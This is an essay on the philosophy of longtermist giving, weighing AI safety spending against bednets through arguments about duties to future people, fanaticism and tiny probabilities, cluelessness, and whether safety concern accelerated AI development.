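Mogensen accepts that a future with happier people in it is better, even if they are different people. What he doubts is that we have a duty to bring it about. In his example, Hiroko has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who will be sighted. (He assumes that blindness lowers welfare, and suggests that readers who disagree substitute another condition.)

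Many people think Hiroko ought to wait. But if her only choice were between the blind child and no child, and she would be equally content either way, surely she could have the child. If the choice were between a sighted child and no child, surely she could remain childless. Mogensen asks why, then, she may not have the blind child instead of the sighted one. He grants that permissions don't always combine like this, so he hasn't proved that she may. But he thinks anyone who says she must wait needs to explain why, and he finds none of the available explanations satisfactory.

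He then argues that higher stakes wouldn't create a duty. If Hiroko may make this choice once, he thinks, she may make it repeatedly, even though the total difference in value grows without limit. This step is less convincing, because someone may be free to refuse any one request for charity without being free to refuse every request she ever gets.

Greaves and MacAskill reply with the example of climate policy. Most of the expected damage from climate change will affect people not yet born, and any serious policy will change who those people are. If that removed our duties to improve their lives, governments would have little reason to protect them from climate change, a conclusion Greaves and MacAskill think is clearly wrong.

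It is a good reply to anyone who thinks that changing who will exist removes every duty to future people, but it doesn't show that we must make good lives better. Emissions cause damage, and a duty not to damage others may be stricter than a duty to improve their lives. Mogensen also points out that future people will probably be richer and healthier than we are, so most improvements would replace people who have good lives with people who have better ones. A duty to make improvements seems least plausible in such cases. But the reason against creating lives that are not worth living can require us to prevent a dictatorship that would make life that bad.

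The far future could justify a donor's choices even if she has no duty to it. Rhys Southan, summarising Mogensen's paper, suggests that the future's value might even excuse us from some duties to people alive now. A donor could then choose AI work over bednets, or the reverse, without acting wrongly.

### Reasons to survive that don't count unborn lives

In "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?" (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues from a contractualist standpoint that people who never exist can't object to extinction, and that the loss of civilisation does not in itself wrong anyone. Causing extinction can still be wrong because of its effect on people who do exist, who may die early or in pain, or despair because nobody will come after them. If everyone freely chose to have no children and lived out a contented life, nobody would be wronged. On her account, the case against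 an AI catastrophe rests on the interests of existing people.

Other philosophers think this leaves something out. Samuel Scheffler asks in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) how we would react if we learned that no more children would be born. Nobody would die early, but he thinks long-term research and many other projects would seem much less worth doing. He concludes that much of what we value depends on other people living after us. Adams (1989), in "Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?", criticises Parfit's impersonal ethics and bases concern for the future on a commitment to humanity's shared projects, such as the search for knowledge and a more just society. Johann Frick argues in "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017) that humanity is valuable in itself, so we can have reason to preserve it without having reason to create as many people as possible.

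These arguments explain why extinction seems worse than the deaths it would involve, and they may justify spending a great deal to prevent it. But they don't make its badness proportional to the number of future lives lost, so they don't support multiplying a tiny probability by 10²⁴. They also change how we should judge AI successors. On Frick's view, replacing humanity would be a loss even if the AI systems were happy, while on Adams's view it might matter whether they carried on our projects.

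The value of survival must also have limits. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, examines McMahan's intuition that human extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes. She worries that extinction would then count as worse than survival even when survival makes things much worse for many people. In the case of AI, this would mean preferring a permanent dictatorship full of suffering to human extinction.

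### Surviving and flourishing

Avoiding extinction and AI takeover is not the only way to improve the far future. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives may be about as important. The essay opens a series that includes Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which models the expected value of the future as

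V = S × F,

where S is the probability of avoiding a future of near-zero value, and F is the expected value of the future if we do, as a fraction of the best we could feasibly achieve.

MacAskill illustrates this with S at 80% and F at 10%, which makes V 8%. Eliminating every threat to survival would raise V to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would achieve the same gain. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would raise V to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

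These numbers measure the size of each problem, not how much a dollar would achieve. MacAskill thinks work on flourishing is probably less tractable, which he calls the strongest argument against his view. He suggests preventing people from using AI to concentrate power, giving AI systems good values, and working on space governance and the rights of digital beings. His nearer goal is what he calls viatopia, rather than a designed utopia. Viatopia is a society with little existential risk, many moral outlooks and careful collective decisions, which could find its own way to a very good future.

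Some readers replied that survival is much less likely than MacAskill assumes. One commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* who works on AI alignment argued that estimates of disaster below 10% don't withstand scrutiny. But MacAskill's example already allows a 20% chance that we don't survive. If S is the probability of survival and F is the level of flourishing if we survive, fixing survival would gain F × (1 − S) and fixing flourishing would gain S × (1 − F), which are equal when S = F. With F at 10%, survival becomes the larger problem only if its probability is below 10%.

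The estimate of F is more open to dispute. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) defend a low figure, arguing that even a world without poverty or oppression could fall far short of the best possible. That is easier to believe if value keeps growing with the number of happy people. On a person-affecting view, trillions of additional happy people wouldn't make the future better, so a world where everyone had an excellent life would be much closer to the best. The case for flourishing therefore depends partly on the same disputes as the case for survival.

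Another commenter argued that improving the future is the safer aim, because survival could be bad if it led to vast numbers of suffering digital minds. The reply was that few ways of improving the future are reliably good. For example, giving digital minds rights might protect them, but they could soon outnumber people and take power from them. A third commenter pointed out that competition has driven much of human progress and also drives AI risk, so a single world authority might make humanity more likely to survive but less likely to flourish.

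Mogensen's argument applies more directly to this programme than to preventing catastrophe, because much of the programme would replace good lives with better lives for different people. MacAskill doesn't claim that we must always do the most good, and he grants that special obligations to people alive now generally favour work on survival. Of his suggestions, preventing a concentration of power has the broadest support among the views considered here, because it could prevent lives that are not worth living as well as make good lives better.

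## Should a tiny chance of a vast benefit guide our choices?

Suppose someone can save a thousand lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option, but it will almost certainly save nobody. Greaves and MacAskill use this example to illustrate what they consider one of the most plausible ways their own argument could fail. They find it intuitive that saving the thousand is at least permissible.

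Fanaticism means preferring a minute chance of a large enough payoff to any certain modest benefit. Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value must accept fanaticism, because however small the probability, some payoff is large enough to make up for it.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, shows how a stranger could exploit someone who lets a tiny chance of a vast benefit guide their choices. A mugger who has forgotten his gun claims magical powers and promises that if Blaise Pascal hands over his wallet, he will repay him tomorrow in extra days of happy life. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in ten quadrillion (10¹⁶). The mugger therefore offers a thousand quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days, which makes the promise worth 100 days in expectation. Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his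 wallet. Yudkowsky had named the problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

One reply, which Baumann (2009) suggests in *Counting on numbers*, is that Pascal should trust the mugger less as the promised reward grows. If the chance of receiving n days is always below one in n, no promise is worth more than the wallet. This may answer the mugger, but longtermists don't base their estimates of the size of the future on a stranger's word. In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it. If 10²⁴ people are still to come, a one-in-10²⁴ chance of saving them has the same expected value as saving one life.

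### The devil's offers

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to maintain that expected value works for ordinary probabilities but breaks down for tiny ones. A dying woman has a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Then he offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. After n swaps, she has a ticket for 10ⁿ years that works with probability 0.999ⁿ.

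| Swaps | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | About 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | About 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each swap takes away a thousandth of her chance of winning but makes the prize ten times larger, so it would seem silly to refuse. Yet if she accepts all 50,000, she will almost certainly die that night.

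She can accept the last ticket, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless and which amounts to fanaticism. She can be timid and refuse some swap, however large the devil makes the prize. Or she can deny that "better than" carries over from step to step, so that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. These are the only options, because if a big enough prize always makes up for a slight drop in probability, and "better than" carries over, then a long enough chain of slight drops leads from a certain prize to a better ticket with any chance above zero, however small.

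Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity, though they think their paradox is a fair reason to take that option more seriously. Giving it up would leave her without a stable choice. If she prefers each new ticket to the one before, but her original ticket to the last one, her preferences run in a circle, and the devil could charge her a small fee for every swap and then sell her the original back.

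### What it costs to refuse

It is most natural to refuse a swap when the prize is already so large that more years hardly matter. Refusing there implies an upper limit on value, or at least on utility, the weight that value has in decisions. Beckstead and Thomas object that such a limit makes people absurdly cautious even at ordinary odds. Suppose a coin toss brings ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Accepting one extra second of misery on tails would raise the prize on heads to 10⁸⁰ years. If ten billion years is already close enough to the limit, the extra second outweighs all the extra years.

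They also have an argument against timidity that doesn't assume a limit. A machine has a 10% chance of switching on and saving 1,000 lives. On a timid theory, this might be no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large. An engineer alters the machine so that when it switches on, it usually saves 10,000 people, but one time in a hundred it malfunctions and saves 999. That is surely an improvement. She alters it again, so that it usually saves 100,000 people and saves 998 in a malfunction. After a thousand such alterations, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and saves nobody when it malfunctions. On the timid theory, this is no better than the original machine. Anyone who accepts the theory must therefore conclude that at least one alteration was not an improvement, although each one multiplied the number of people usually saved by ten and meant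 only one fewer saved in a malfunction.

If value has an upper limit, the value of helping people also depends on the lives of others whom nobody can affect. If the universe already contains enough value, saving another life adds almost nothing. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, revives an example that Parfit used against the average view of population. Whether a donor should take a gamble today could depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism may have to prefer the safe option even when they know that, whatever they learned about the ancient world, they would then prefer the gamble.

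In *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, Bottomley and Williamson (2024) resist his conclusion by allowing attitudes to risk to vary with the stakes. People are often more careful when more is at stake, and that may be reasonable. But anyone who turns down the gamble for this reason is still timid, and so still has to say which change to the machine was a mistake.

### What it costs to accept

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism and tests it on a case as difficult for the view as those its critics raise. A donor can spend $2,000 on bednets, which will certainly prevent one death, or on research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research will almost certainly fail, because the universe probably has the wrong structure for it, but if it succeeded, infinitely many happy lives might follow. According to fanaticism, funding the research is better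 even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive, but he distrusts his intuition because people handle small probabilities badly. He cites research in which jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another study, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These findings are good reasons for humility, but they don't favour fanaticism in particular. Someone who can't feel the difference between one in 100 and one in a million might dismiss small chances too quickly or treat one in 10¹⁰⁰ as a real prospect.

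Recklessness also leads to problems with infinite expected value. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, but every prize is finite. A reckless player would swap any prize she won for another ticket, so she ranks the ticket above every prize it could bring. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories face a version of this problem even if they don't rank options by expected value.

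A reckless theory also ranks any chance of an infinite payoff above any finite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a utopia but are not quite certain that infinite value is impossible. Reckless descendants would probably keep spending nearly everything on looking for infinite value.

Kowalczyk's argument for fanaticism in *Saving Fanaticism* is more persuasive because it involves only finite numbers of lives and is limited to rescues. In its main example, a volcano threatens one person on a small island and four on a large one. A rescue boat is certain to reach the small island but has only a one-in-three chance of reaching the large one. Suppose first that nobody knows who is where. Each of the five has a 1/5 chance of being on the small island, so going there gives each person a 3/15 chance of survival. Going to the large island gives each person a 4/5 × 1/3,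 or 4/15, chance, so all five would want the captain to try for the large island.

Now suppose the captain finds the address book. The number of people she would save in calm or stormy seas is the same as before, and it shouldn't matter who they are. The large island is therefore still the better choice. With n people on the small island, m on the large one and a probability p of reaching the large one, each person's chances are

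n/(n + m) if the boat goes to the small island, and pm/(n + m) if it goes to the large one.

The large island is the better choice whenever pm is greater than n, and this holds however small p is, as long as m is large enough. Even people who ignore tiny probabilities in their own lives would want the higher chance of survival. It would be odd to ignore a possibility on their behalf that none of them would ignore themselves.

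The argument has two limits when applied to extinction. It concerns which option is better, not which we ought to choose. It also covers only people who already exist, whereas extinction would prevent future people from ever existing. To extend the argument to them, we must assume that their absence is a loss, which person-affecting views deny.

Someone who thinks fanaticism is probably false may still find it hard to avoid being a fanatic. Suppose she isn't sure which theory of value is right and treats this like any other uncertainty, by maximising expected utility. Under modest assumptions, her utility function is then a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + …, with a positive weight on each theory she gives any credence. If one of them has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so even a 1% credence in a reckless theory makes her reckless. Letting the most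 extreme theory win every time seems a strange way to be open-minded, and Beckstead and Thomas grant that this result may be an objection to treating moral uncertainty in that way.

### Drawing a line

A simpler way to stop the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714, and Bradley Monton defends it in "How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility" (2019). The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000, while Monton sets it at about one in two quadrillion.

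Beckstead and Thomas consider the view that we should ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. They point out that any outcome becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail. A one-in-two chance of ten happy years consists of countless ways those years might go, each with a probability below the threshold, and ignoring them all would make the offer worthless. They repair the view by ignoring only the best and worst results that together have less than the threshold probability, except to break ties. But the repaired view still implies, strangely, that creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating one good life with a probability just above it.

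Christian Tarsney proposes a less arbitrary place to draw the line in "Expected Value, to a Point" (2025). He begins with stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. This principle alone doesn't settle the choice between saving one life for certain and an even chance of saving three, because the gamble gives a better chance of saving three but a worse chance of saving anyone. But the value of the whole world also depends on many things we can't affect and know little about. If this background value is uncertain enough, each possible total is about as likely as its neighbours. Saving one life for certain then raises the chance of reaching any given total by a small amount d, while the even chance of saving three raises it by about 1.5d. The gamble is now better at every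 level, so even a cautious person should take it.

This works only while the possible benefit is small compared with the uncertainty about everything else. When a minute chance of an extreme benefit accounts for the difference in expected value, dominance may no longer settle the choice, and Tarsney concludes that it is then permissible either to follow expected value or to depart from it. His *Against Anti-Fanaticism* likewise favours a middle position, on which it can be rational to have no settled preference between a certain benefit and a tiny chance of a vast one. That seems the most reasonable response to a paradox in which every definite answer has such serious drawbacks, but it gives donors no guidance on how to use their money.

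### Is AI work a long shot?

Greaves and MacAskill estimate, based on their own judgement of what the money achieves, that $1 billion of AI safety spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. People wear helmets and seat belts to guard against a one-in-a-million risk of death, about the risk of cycling 35 miles, and nobody calls this fanatical. A society that acts on a probability ten times as large can hardly be fanatical just because the probability is small.

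Comparing the society's billion-dollar spending to wearing a helmet or seat belt leaves out what else the money could do. Nobody dies because a cyclist wears a helmet, but the same billion dollars spent on bednets would save about 250,000 people. Seat belts show that a one-in-100,000 chance is worth some sacrifice, but we need a further argument to show that it is worth forgoing the chance to save those people.

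A single donor's chance of making a difference is far smaller. If the effect of a gift is proportional to its size, $10,000 lowers the risk by one in ten billion. (The working paper bases this figure on a $10 billion programme, apparently a slip, since that would give one in 100 billion.) Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any everyday decision relies on such a small probability. Their closest example is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which cuts the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they suspect that people don't wear one for that reason.

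The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such risks with voting. But Andrew Gelman and colleagues estimated that an average voter in the 2008 US presidential election had about a one-in-60-million chance of deciding it. That is more than 150 times the donor's chance.

The table uses the same lower bound. The last row assumes that every billion dollars achieves as much as the one before, which is surely too optimistic.

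| Who decides | Spending | Chance of averting catastrophe | Lives the money would save through bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One donor | $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 2.5 |
| A society, for one programme | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Humanity, until the whole 0.1% risk is gone | $100 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 25 million |

With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, AI work saves 4,000 times as many lives in expectation as bednets in every row. The row therefore doesn't matter to someone who maximises expected value, but it does to someone who ignores small probabilities. Buffon's threshold would rule out the donor's gift and the billion-dollar programme but not humanity's whole effort. With a threshold of exactly one in 100,000, a $900 million programme would be worth nothing, while a $1.1 billion programme would be worth 1.1 billion lives.

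There is a good case for judging a collective effort as a whole rather than judging each contribution separately. Petra Kosonen argues that concern for the far future can survive even if we ignore tiny probabilities. In one of her examples, an asteroid is almost certain to hit the Earth unless stopped, and many defence systems could fire at it. Each has a minute chance of success, but together they would probably stop it. If each operator ignores her own minute chance, nobody fires. AI donors are in a similar position, because 100,000 gifts of $10,000 would fund the billion-dollar programme.

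Judging choices together doesn't justify every long shot. If a million people gave their wallets to the mugger, they would be no more likely to get their happy days, because either he has magical powers or he doesn't. Similarly, no amount of money will make positronium research succeed if the universe has the wrong structure. But more money for AI safety should raise the chance of success, at least if research and regulation can solve the problem. This difference between AI work and the mugging doesn't depend on where anyone puts the threshold.

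Even so, Curran's doubt about disaster-prevention programmes applies here too, because humanity won't get enough attempts to expect the successes to make up for the failures. A hundred thousand independent programmes at $1 billion each would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. The case for trying must therefore rest on the value of the chance itself.

The larger estimates of the number of future lives depend on a second small probability. A one-in-a-trillion chance that humanity fills the Milky Way accounts for 10²⁴ expected lives. Multiplying that chance by the one-in-100,000 chance that the money averts a catastrophe gives a probability of one in 10¹⁷, which even Monton would consider small enough to ignore. Anyone worried about fanaticism should therefore use the estimate of 10¹⁴ lives instead.

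An upper limit on value could still put bednets ahead of AI work, but only if the limit is low. If no future can be worth more than saving 25 billion lives for certain, a one-in-100,000 chance of securing such a future is worth at most 250,000 lives, the same as the bednets. With a limit of a trillion lives, the AI programme could be worth 40 times as much as the bednets.

All these comparisons take the probabilities as given, though nobody can measure a chance of one in ten billion. Kowalczyk imagines a reliable expert who says that a small donation has a one-in-80-quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. If the estimate could be off by one in 100 quadrillion in either direction, the donation might save anything from 0.25 to 2.25 lives in expectation, and the donor can't tell whether it beats saving one person for certain. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend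 similarly advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. The case for giving to AI safety would survive a much larger error, because the estimated benefit is so much greater than that of bednets, but only if the donor is right that her gift lowers the risk at all.

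## Can anyone know what will help the far future?

A gift to AI safety could do some good now and still fail to improve the far future. Its effects might fade, leaving the world in ten thousand years much as it would have been without the gift. Or they might last, but nobody can tell whether they will be good or bad on balance. Because the future is so large, even a small benefit can add up if it persists, which makes fading a less serious objection. But a mistake can persist too, so not knowing whether the effects will be good or bad becomes a more serious one.

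### Effects that fade

*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2023) begins with the poor record of forecasting. Political and economic experts often do little better than chance, their accuracy declines as they look further ahead, and there is no proper data on forecasts more than a century out.

He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Reducing existential risk would make it slightly more likely that a civilisation exists a thousand years from now. Two kinds of event could later cancel that difference. Another catastrophe could destroy the civilisation the money had helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species could evolve or arrive from elsewhere and take its place. If these events happen at a constant rate of r a year, the chance that the difference still exists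 after t years is e^(−rt), so r works like a discount rate.

If people never leave the solar system, the value of the risk-reduction grant is roughly

V = p × v / r,

where p is the increase in the probability of surviving the next thousand years and v is the amount of healthy life in each year after that. Tarsney picks pessimistic values on purpose. He supposes that all of humanity's labour for a thousand years could raise the probability of survival by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys 20,000 of those 10¹⁶ working hours. This makes p equal to 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If v is six billion healthy years, the grant beats the health programmes only when r is below about one in 83 million a year. Tarsney calls this extremely demanding, since the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth may exceed it.

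In his other model, humanity starts to settle the stars in a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of time, so the value at stake grows for a long time before the discounting outweighs this growth. The table shows the grant's value as a multiple of the health programmes' value.

| Average time between cancelling events | Humanity stays in the solar system | Humanity settles the stars |
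|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

On these inputs, the case for reducing risk depends heavily on space settlement. But p may be far too low. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI implies that $1 million lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100 million, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's figure. With that value, the grant wins even in the solar-system model as long as r is below 0.6% a year. (This assumes that a humanity that escapes the AI catastrophe also survives everything else in the next thousand years.)

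Tarsney keeps his low value for p and allows for uncertainty about the rest. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles the stars, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is then no more than one in a million, that alone makes the grant worth 47 times as much as the health programmes. A further one-in-a-million chance that the settlers use each star to run vast numbers of happy digital minds raises the figure to about 160 billion. One reviewer thought the chance of such a future might be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney considers overconfident.

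Fading effects therefore don't defeat longtermism for someone who maximises expected value. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities has to defend a higher value of p to reach the same conclusion. Fading also affects which longtermist projects to choose. A later government can repeal a law on AI, and a law that fails this year may pass in ten, whereas extinction is permanent unless something replaces us. Tarsney suggests that reducing existential risk may do more good than reforming institutions or values for this reason.

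He assumes throughout that p, the difference the grant makes to the chance of survival, is positive. It would be negative if the grant did more harm than good.

### When random effects cancel

James Lenman argued in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) that we have almost no idea which acts have the best consequences, because most consequences are far beyond what we can foresee. Mogensen illustrates the problem in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) with a priest's story that Johann Kühberger, as a boy, rescued the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

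Hilary Greaves replied in "Cluelessness" (2016) that this ignorance is harmless for ordinary choices. Suppose someone can go shopping on Monday or Tuesday. Either trip will slightly change who is born later, so either could lead to the birth of a tyrant. But we have no reason to think a tyrant is more likely if she goes on Monday than on Tuesday, so the two risks cancel out and she can choose the day with shorter queues. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

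Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the Prospects of Longtermism*, argue that accidental effects are more likely to be harmful than beneficial, because it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. The accidental effects of the two shopping trips would still cancel out, since neither trip has more of them. The argument would count against a project that has far more accidental effects than the alternative.

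### When there are reasons on both sides

Bednets are a harder case. Saving children may increase the population, but parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. A larger population may damage the environment, or it may produce more inventions. Any of these changes could slightly raise or lower the risk of extinction. We have some evidence about these effects, unlike the birth of a tyrant, but it points both ways and nobody knows how to weigh it. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness.

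One response is to make the best estimate one can and choose the option with the higher expected value. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, notes that Greaves thinks this may be correct. Mogensen calls this response naive because he thinks the evidence doesn't support any exact probability. He considers using imprecise credences instead, which represent a person's beliefs as a set of probability assignments, each consistent with her evidence.

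Suppose $1 billion of AI safety funding will either mainly make AI safer, lowering the risk of catastrophe by 2 in 100,000, or mainly bring dangerous AI sooner, raising the risk by the same amount. If the chance that it helps is 60%, it lowers the risk by 0.4 in 100,000 on average (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2). With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, that saves an average of 400 million lives. If the chance is only 45%, the funding raises the risk by 0.2 in 100,000 and loses an average of 200 million lives. The same money spent on bednets saves 250,000 people, leaving aside bednets' own long-run effects. If the evidence allows any probability from 45% to 60%, AI funding is better than bednets on some reasonable estimates and worse on others.

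A probability estimate would settle the matter only if it were very precise, because when help and harm are almost equally likely, a small error about which is likelier reverses the result. If AI funding had a 50.01% chance of helping, it would save an expected 400,000 lives and do more good than bednets, but at 49.99% it would cause an expected 400,000 deaths.

The maximality rule says that an option is permissible unless some alternative has higher expected value on every probability assignment under consideration. Mogensen uses it to compare bednets with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 each. He argues that someone who cares only about the impartial good need not prefer bednets, because their long-run effects are so unclear. He doubts that she must prefer work on AI or dangerous pathogens either, since we have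 no good evidence that it achieves its ultimate aims. He admits he can't prove our evidence is this ambiguous, and he is still inclined to believe the usual rankings.

The rule has odd results. In an example from Adam Elga, one bet pays $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, while a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if someone's probability for the claim ranges from, say, 10% to 90%, the rule allows them to decline each bet in turn and gain nothing.

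A stricter rule permits only options that come out best on at least one assignment, and it could rule out bednets. On the assignments where AI safety funding does harm by speeding up AI, a campaign to slow AI down might do far more good than bednets. Bednets would then never come out best, even though we couldn't tell which AI project was best. This argument requires a way to slow AI down without equally serious side effects, and such a campaign might let a more careless developer take the lead.

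Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, objects that a set of probabilities is as arbitrary as a single one. If the evidence gives us no reason to choose 52%, it also gives us no reason to choose 45% and 60% as the limits of a range. She proposes instead that we should be uncertain about what to believe. Her objection to sharp limits is a good one, but it gives a donor no more reason to trust 52%.

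### Considerations nobody has thought of

Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would not have thought to hasten the scientific and industrial revolutions and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. People today may be missing something equally important.

Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a series of essays in 2025 that this unawareness is a different problem from ordinary uncertainty. Someone rolling a die doesn't know which of six outcomes will happen, but someone considering the effects of AI over a million years can't list the outcomes. Even those she can name, such as "humans stay in control", include futures of very different value. In one of his examples, a person who has never heard of the danger of misaligned AI might want superintelligence sooner, to protect humanity from other threats, but learning of that danger could reverse her plans.

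DiGiovanni concludes that impartial concern for everyone, everywhere and at all times, gives us no reason to prefer one action over another, such as working on AI risk over living an ordinary life. Other values, such as honesty and loyalty to one's family, can still guide us. His argument is still disputed. In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of it, and readers were invited to question him in *AMA*.

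Some critics compare our position to that of an ordinary chess player, who can't see what a grandmaster would see but still has good reason to defend her king. The comparison is only partly reassuring. Chess players know that defending the king helps because they have seen how millions of games ended, but nobody has seen how any attempt to improve the next million years turned out. The comparison works better for the narrower claim that a particular safety measure makes an AI catastrophe less likely, because people can at least test the measure on existing systems.

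### How Greaves and MacAskill reply

Greaves and MacAskill answer five versions of the worry that no one can know what will help the far future. They agree that purely random effects, such as those of choosing which day to go shopping, cancel out. Funding AI safety is different, they argue, because it might have its intended effect. They think it would be "overly pessimistic" to insist that success is no more likely than doing harm. Assuming that success is more likely is a sensible starting point for most projects, but many well-meant projects have backfired, and a donor needs to look at how hers might.

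Some defenders of longtermism respond to the problem of unawareness, that we haven't thought of every possibility, by including a catch-all for the ones we've missed. They add that overlooking the best option doesn't make the options we know about any worse. Both points are right, but someone still has to put a value on the catch-all, and it is hard to see how a medieval planner could have done so sensibly.

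They also consider the objection that their probabilities are arbitrary. They accept that no conclusive argument supports one set of numbers, but they think it would be unreasonable to adopt the pessimistic combination on which bednets do more expected good than AI work. They respond in much the same way to the objection from imprecise credences, which represent uncertainty with a set of probabilities instead of a single estimate. They argue that no reasonable set would include numbers so unfavourable to AI work, though they admit this is less clear.

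That reply is the weakest of the five, because it considers only how small the benefit might be. In the example above, the funding might do harm, and no lower limit on the size of its effect can rule that out. Those who give this reply could say that any probability below 50% is unreasonable, but the critic disputes that very claim. The reply on unawareness is the next weakest.

Greaves and MacAskill's fifth reply concerns ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. Such people may prefer bednets, whose near-term benefits have better evidence behind them. Greaves and MacAskill argue that an altruist should care about ambiguity in how the world will go, not in how much difference she makes to it. Suppose she already stands to win $100 if the unknown urn yields a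 red ball. Adding a bet that pays $100 if the same draw is black would make her total winnings certain. Similarly, work on existential risk need not make the world's prospects more ambiguous, because the risk is already very unclear. They also think ambiguity aversion is irrational. Some philosophers disagree, but the first point is strong enough without this claim.

### Did concern about AI risk make AI safer or faster?

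In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit that December, and the email became public during Musk's later lawsuit against it. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, hoping to influence its approach to safety. In 2021, Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Its "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023) argues that some of the most important safety research requires access to the most advanced models.

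Critics say that safety concerns created a race by helping to start two companies, which attracted money and talented researchers and each gave their rivals a reason to hurry. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, because his warnings had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI.

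The dispute extends to safety research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the system to produce outputs that the second model predicts people will prefer. Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017 as a way to teach AI goals that are hard to write down. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same method, so research intended to make AI follow people's wishes also helped make it a popular product.

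Christiano defended the work in "Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research" (2023), arguing that researchers would struggle to tackle harder safety problems before they had put basic solutions into practice. He thought useful chatbots would have appeared fairly soon anyway, and that a delay would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more abruptly. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, doubted that other training methods would have been nearly as flexible or as easy to control.

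Anthropic's defenders can point out that the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. They can also argue that powerful AI was coming anyway, and that it is better to have safety-minded people among those building it. But people who helped build these systems have an obvious interest in believing this.

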